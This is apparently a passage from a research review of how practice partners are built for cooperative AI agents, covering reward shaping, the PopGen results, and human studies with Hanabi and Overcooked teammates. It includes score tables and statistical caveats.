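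The researchers tested this in a game structured much like the stag hunt. The first agent either takes a safe route worth 9 points or leads both agents to a state where each picks a or b. Matching choices earn 10 points and mismatched choices lose 10. The risky route scores higher on average than the safe one only if the agents match more than 95 percent of the time, since 10 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 9. The game has three equilibria: the safe route, both picking a, and both picking b. They ran each version 100 times.

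| Bonus | Result of training |
|---|---|
| None | Agents take the risky route and match in 72 percent of final episodes |
| Potential that favours matching | They do so in 100 percent |
| Potential that favours mismatching | They never do so and take the safe route |
| Ordinary bonus of 30 for mismatching, with smaller ones on the way | They learn to mismatch |

The most useful part of the experiment is the comparison between the last two versions, which both encourage mismatching. The bad potential ruined the agents' chances of the best outcome, but it couldn't make them mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium of the original game. The ordinary bonus could, because its 30 points outweigh a loss of 10 and so gave the agents a new preference.

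A potential therefore can't make a chef prefer tomatoes, but a designer can put that preference in the reward and add a potential to help the chef learn it faster.

A potential can also steer training towards one of several equally good conventions. In the landmark game, a higher potential near the west landmark should lead a pair to meet there, while the game's reward stays the same. Teiletche and colleagues found that a pool of four self-play policies covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. Steering one policy towards each landmark would be a simple way to cover them all. Scripting an agent to walk to a given landmark is simpler still, but potentials might be an easy way to get variety in a game that is hard to script.

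However, how well a potential works depends on how good the designer's guess is. Abboud and Gal compared their learned reward with a potential based on the distance to the goal in grid squares. That potential raised the total for 16 agents only from 1,213 to 1,307. Obstacles filled 30 percent of the grid, so the shortest route by this measure was often blocked.

### Did discrete actions cause PopGen's failures?

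Teiletche and colleagues attribute the low adherence of reward-trained partners in foraging and cooking to small changes in a reward often failing to separate a few discrete actions, but they didn't test this. The explanation is reasonable but limited. If one action is worth 10 and another is worth 8, adding 1 to the second doesn't change which one the agent prefers. An agent that can move in any direction can respond to a small change in reward by altering its course a little. But the landmark game and Predator-Prey, where agents do move freely, also contain all-or-nothing choices, such as which landmark to visit or whether to chase a stag. For example, a hunter who can run in any direction still ignores a bonus of 1 if the other hunter joins less than half the time.

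The scores only partly fit the explanation. On new starting positions, the programs' lead in adherence was about 5 percentage points larger in the cooking game than in the landmark game, and most of the scores behind that difference have a margin of error of more than 5 points. The pattern is clearer on the positions that the repair loop used. There, the lead was 65 points in foraging, 25 in cooking and 24 in the StarCraft battle, which also has discrete actions, compared with 13 in the landmark game and 12 in Predator-Prey. But these games differ in many ways, so the pattern can't show which difference matters.

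Some of the researchers' other results count against discrete actions as the explanation for poor performance in foraging. The language model that chose its own moves used no reward, and it too did worst in foraging and best in Predator-Prey. So part of the difficulty comes from the foraging game itself, or from judging behaviour in it. Reinforcement learning also works with six actions when the reward is suitable. Cooperators trained on the foraging game's own reward, with self-play partners, collected about 80 percent of the food by value, even when paired with partners they had not trained with.

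The amount of training may matter more. Teiletche and colleagues trained their cooperators for 4 million frames in foraging and cooking, 30 million in the landmark game and 80 million in Predator-Prey. If they divided training similarly for the reward-trained partners, those in the two discrete games had far less time to learn. That would fit the cooking results, where the self-play policies also never learned to serve soup, even though serving earned points. It fits foraging less well, because 4 million frames were enough for cooperators to learn the game's own reward. In foraging, the rewards the language model wrote are a more likely cause.

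Researchers could test the original explanation by limiting agents in the landmark game to four directions, retraining them on the same rewards, and seeing whether adherence drops. PopGen's comparison produced both a program and a reward for every description, so researchers could also score each program under its matching reward, without new training. In foraging, if a program that behaves as described earns more reward than the trained partner, the partner needs longer training or a better shaping reward. If the program earns less, more training won't help, and the language model should rewrite the reward.

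## Which agents work better with people and unfamiliar partners

Even a practice partner that behaves exactly as intended is useful only if the cooperator trained with it later works well with people. Researchers have judged this by the team's score, by which teammate people prefer, and by how predictable people find their teammate. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Researchers using Hanabi have mostly compared hand-coded agents with learned ones, which shows what kind of teammate suits people. Studies of the cooking game have compared learned agents trained with different partners, which is more relevant to designing practice partners.

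### Similar scores, different ratings

An agent that plays well with unfamiliar programs may play badly with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) gathers published scores for two-player games, including those of these four agents.

| Agent | Type | With a copy of itself | With other programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
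| Intentional AI | Hand-coded | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI | Hand-coded | 18.9 | Not reported | About 15 |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Both hand-coded agents follow principles of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out. The learned agents score much higher with copies of themselves and with other programs, but they lose that lead when they play with people. The scores come from separate experiments, but that alone is unlikely to explain SAD+AUX's fall from 21.1 to 9.2.

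Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which the same people played with both a hand-coded agent and a learned one. They chose SmartBot, the hand-coded agent with the highest score when paired with a copy of itself, and Other-Play, whose training method is meant to prevent private conventions. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order of the agents. Participants rated the teamwork after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

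The scores showed no significant difference between the agents (p = 0.709). A real difference could have gone undetected, because 29 people is a small sample and Hanabi scores depend partly on the order of the cards, which differed from game to game. But people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it more reliable and the better player. Mental effort was the only subjective measure without a clear winner. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

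Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored much lower with it. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 points in at least one game with Other-Play. Over three games, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

The 19 people who rated their own experience highly gave Other-Play lower ratings than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which stops working when a teammate is unpredictable. As support, they point out that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot, but the correlations (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play) are too close to support the explanation.

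They propose two changes to learned agents, neither of which the experiment tested. One is a filter that blocks obvious mistakes, which amounts to a hand-written rule on top of a trained policy. The other is a larger penalty in the reward for moves that break a teammate's trust. The filter would guarantee that the agent never makes the listed mistakes. The penalty might also discourage unlisted mistakes, if the designer can define broken trust well enough to detect it.

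### People don't always prefer written rules

SmartBot and Other-Play are only two agents, so people may have liked SmartBot for reasons other than hand-coding. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested more agents with 241 people. It first evaluated each agent without human players, using measures based on task performance, information theory and game theory, and then checked which measures correlated with people's ratings.

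The team's score only weakly predicted how people rated the teamwork. The correlation was 0.35, so differences in score account for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings. Part of that correlation came from RandomBot, an agent that moves at random, which makes it both low-scoring and frustrating to play with. Without RandomBot, the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation.

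In the larger experiment, some of the best-rated agents were trained with off-belief learning, which discourages agents from reading private meanings into each other's moves. People rated these agents above the hand-coded ones, so their preference for SmartBot over Other-Play in the earlier experiment, from 2021, doesn't show that people prefer hand-written rules in general.

A more recent experiment again favoured a hand-coded agent, but over a weak learned one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with Piers, which works through nine rules in order, and two with a learned Rainbow agent. After each pair of games, the students rated how cooperative their teammate had seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.1 for people, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for Rainbow.

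Piers's ratings came surprisingly close to a human teammate's. The students learned whether each teammate was a person or a program before they rated it, so some of the remaining gap may reflect their opinion of programs. That opinion can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs.

However, Attig and colleagues were testing a questionnaire, so they wanted teammates of clearly different quality and expected Rainbow to do worst. Rainbow had trained only with Piers. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that Rainbow agents trained with hand-coded partners mostly played well only with the partners they had trained with, although training with one of the hand-coded partners led to a much more general policy. The students' low ratings for Rainbow are therefore weaker evidence against learned agents in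 general than against training an agent with a single partner, even one that people like.

### A practice partner modelled on one person

Kantack's agent Cyclone, which chooses its moves by weighing twelve factors, shows that a program can also be a good practice partner. One version of Cyclone imitates Kantack's own play. He used it as the practice partner for the version that entered the 2021 contest, adjusting that version's weights to score as highly as possible with the imitation.

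The same people played with all seven agents in the contest, without knowing which was which. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent trained by off-belief learning and close to the 17 that pairs of people average on an online Hanabi site.

Cyclone's weights may explain why it did well. The version that entered the contest puts far more weight than the imitation on discarding cards the team can spare, and over six times as much on whether its teammate will play a card that fits. Kantack thinks it learned to take over the discarding because it judges better than people which cards are safe to lose. An agent that practised only with copies of itself would have had no reason to divide the work this way.

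During development, this version averaged more than 20 points with people, but only two people took part. It may have scored lower in the contest because it had learned to suit one style of play, or because the two groups of people differed in skill. The contest compared complete agents, so it doesn't show how much of Cyclone's performance came from its practice partner and how much from its twelve factors.

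Off-belief learning also fared differently in the contest and the 2025 experiment. An agent trained this way scored well below Cyclone in the contest, but such agents were among the best rated in the experiment. Both results can be right because the contest measured points, while the experiment's ratings measured opinion.

### Cooperators that practised with reward-specified partners

Yu and colleagues tested practice partners more directly in the cooking game, where 60 volunteers played with four trained agents. One agent had trained by hidden-utility self-play (HSP), and the others by the three methods the team had already compared with HSP: fictitious co-play (FCP), maximum-entropy population training (MEP) and trajectory diversity.

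Twelve volunteers played in each of five kitchens, and over 90 percent of all volunteers had never played Overcooked. They first played freely with all four agents for as long as they liked, then ranked the agents by helpfulness. After that, they played 24 games, three with each agent in each starting position, aiming for the highest score they could get.

The researchers slowed the agents down by making them stand still for seven timesteps before each move. In earlier trials, people felt uncomfortable with a much faster teammate because they could add little to the score. Speed can therefore affect people's opinion of an agent regardless of how its partners were made, so experiments that don't control for speed are hard to compare.

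The table shows the average points per game when people were trying to score, averaged over the two starting positions.

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | Trajectory diversity | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
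| Many Orders | 316.9 | 320.6 | 323.6 | 382.5 |

HSP had a clear lead in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it scored about one soup more per game than MEP. An efficient team there passes onions across the middle counter, and HSP was the only agent that could do this from both sides. In Many Orders, the other agents mostly ignored the middle pot, even when their human teammate was trying to use it. HSP collected 5.6 soups per game from that pot, and no other agent collected more than about two.

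The agents scored about the same in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. (In one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the published average and spread for HSP are identical to those for trajectory diversity, so one entry may be a copying error.)

In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average of the four, although the gap to the best was less than one soup and scores varied widely between games. HSP's large lead with the scripted tomato chef in this kitchen disappeared when it played with people.

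The likely reason is that people adapt to the agent, while the scripted chef keeps placing tomatoes whatever the agent does. A person who wants a high score and sees the agent keep adding onions can give up on tomatoes and cook onion soup, which is faster. When people favoured onions, FCP averaged 343.7 points and HSP 340.3, so HSP lost little by having also learned to cook with tomatoes.

HSP responded better when people wanted tomatoes. It was the only agent that added tomatoes to pots that already held some, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. It also spoiled such pots about half as often as the others. Participants generally agreed it was the best partner in this kitchen, even though it didn't help them score more. Scores don't always reflect what people give up to fit in with an agent, and testing with a fixed script exaggerates how many points people would lose.

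### How far to trust the rankings

Yu and colleagues calculate people's preference for one agent over another as the share who ranked the first higher minus the share who ranked the second higher. If nine of the twelve volunteers in a kitchen rank HSP above FCP and three do the opposite, the preference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If one volunteer reversed their ranking, the preference would change by 0.17.

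People strongly preferred HSP in four kitchens. In Coordination Ring, they ranked MEP slightly above HSP, and both well ahead of FCP and trajectory diversity. This is odd because people's main complaint in that kitchen was that players blocked each other, and HSP was the only agent that could make way. With only twelve volunteers, the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

The ranking is better evidence of people's preferences than the scores are, because people made it after free play, when they could cook what they liked. But they ranked the agents by how helpful they were, and a person might find an agent helpful and still find it dull or hard to predict.

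The experiment supports adding partners with their own preferences to a training pool. It can't show whether rewards are the best way to create those partners, because none of the four pools contained hand-coded ones. The cooperator might have learned the same thing from a few scripted chefs that preferred tomatoes.

### Can artificial partners stand in for people?

Experiments with people are expensive, so artificial test partners would be useful if they ranked agents in the same order as people do. ZSC-Eval (Wang et al.) compared the ranking from its reward-specified test partners with a ranking from human players in two kitchens. The rank correlation was 0.90 in one kitchen and 1.00 (identical order) in the other.

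The comparison covered five training methods, so a correlation of 0.90 means that one pair of neighbours in the ranking has swapped places. A random order of the five would match the human ranking exactly once in 120 tries, and match it to within one swap of neighbours about 4 percent of the time. If the two kitchens were independent, random orders would do this well in both about once in 1,600 tries.

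So the agreement is probably real, but it may not be very informative. The kitchens aren't independent, because the same five methods appear in both. If one method is so weak that it would come last in any sensible test, only the order of the other four is in doubt, and a random order of those four would match the other kitchen's to within one swap of neighbours 17 percent of the time. A rank correlation also treats a swap between two nearly equal methods the same as one between a good method and a bad one.

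The comparison includes only learned cooperators, so the agreement doesn't show that these test partners would correctly rank a hand-coded cooperator against a learned one. A hand-coded agent might suit people because it follows their conventions, which partners that learned from rewards may not share.

Yu and colleagues' results in Counter Circuit show how much the choice of test partner can matter. The table gives the average points per game for the two best methods.

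| Teammate in Counter Circuit | MEP | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Models that imitate people | 110.0 | 107.0 |
| Script that puts onions on the middle counter | 111.4 | 148.2 |
| People | 135.7 | 156.6 |

HSP has an advantage with the script and with real people, but not with the models that imitate people. The script tests whether the cooperator will pick up onions that its teammate leaves on the counter, and people also benefited from this skill. But the advantage was 37 points with the script and only 21 with people, and in Distant Tomato a huge gain in score with a script did not occur with people. A hand-coded test partner can reveal a particular weakness without showing how much it will matter to people.

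### Letting people set the weights

HSP's cooperator has to infer what its teammate prefers. A designer could instead let the teammate say how the agent should behave. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) did this in *Controllable Complementarity* with a method called behaviour shaping, which uses much the same event rewards as a reward-specified partner.

A single cooking policy receives three weights as an extra input. The weights apply when the agent itself delivers a dish, puts an onion in a pot or plates a soup. Each training game used new random weights, so the policy learned to adjust its behaviour to them. Both chefs also earned 1 point for every delivered soup, whatever the weights. After training, a person can set each weight to "discourage" (−1), "neutral" (0) or "encourage" (1), which gives 27 combinations without retraining.

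The labels don't have equally strong effects, though. An agent discouraged from delivering loses 1 point when it delivers a soup but also earns 1 for the soup, so it breaks even and may still deliver if nobody else does. An agent discouraged from using onions loses 3 points by filling a pot and earns back only 1 for the soup, so it has a strong reason to leave the onions to its teammate. A person who chose the same word for both jobs would probably expect the agent to be equally reluctant to do either.

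In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent with an ordinary self-play agent in five kitchens. They played 45-second rounds with each and chose the one they preferred. The controls were hidden and all the weights were zero, so any advantage had to come from training rather than from people's control over the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez report that the new agent was the more robust partner. It had practised with copies of itself that had different preferences, which gave it some of the benefits of a varied pool of partners without training each one separately.

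In the second experiment, people found the agent more effective and more enjoyable when they could set the weights themselves. This suggests that behaviour-preferring rewards can also let people choose the behaviour they prefer during play, so the designer doesn't have to guess their preferences.

But people may value having control over the agent, however it was made. A programmer could give a scripted chef the same three settings and define exactly what "discourage" means. Comparing a controllable script with a controllable trained policy would show whether people care how the agent was made. The trained policy should cope better with an awkward kitchen, while the script should follow its settings more strictly.

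### Can people predict what their teammate will do?

Predictability is one of the main arguments for hand-coding, but these experiments measured it only by asking people for their impressions. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, people judged SmartBot more reliable than the other agent and said they understood it better. The 2025 experiment combined predictability with other items in a single rating, so the result doesn't show how much predictability mattered. In the 2026 experiment, the item closest to predictability averaged 3.7 for both Piers and human teammates, and 2.3 for Rainbow.

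These impressions could be wrong. In Attig and colleagues' Hanabi games, students who thought a teammate was competent also tended to rate it as cooperative, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.84. A student may feel that a teammate's good moves were predictable, even without having expected them.

None of these experiments asked people to predict what their teammate would do. Researchers could pause the game before the teammate's turn, ask the person what it will do next, and compare how often people are right about hand-coded and learned agents. Repeating the test after people have read the agent's rules would show whether readable code helps players or only researchers.

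None of these studies compared the ways of making practice partners. PopGen has not yet been tested with people. A fair comparison would train the same kind of cooperator with equal-sized pools of hand-written, reward-specified and model-written partners, then have the same people play with all three cooperators. It should include free play as well as games for points, because the volunteers in Distant Tomato preferred a cooperator that didn't raise their score.
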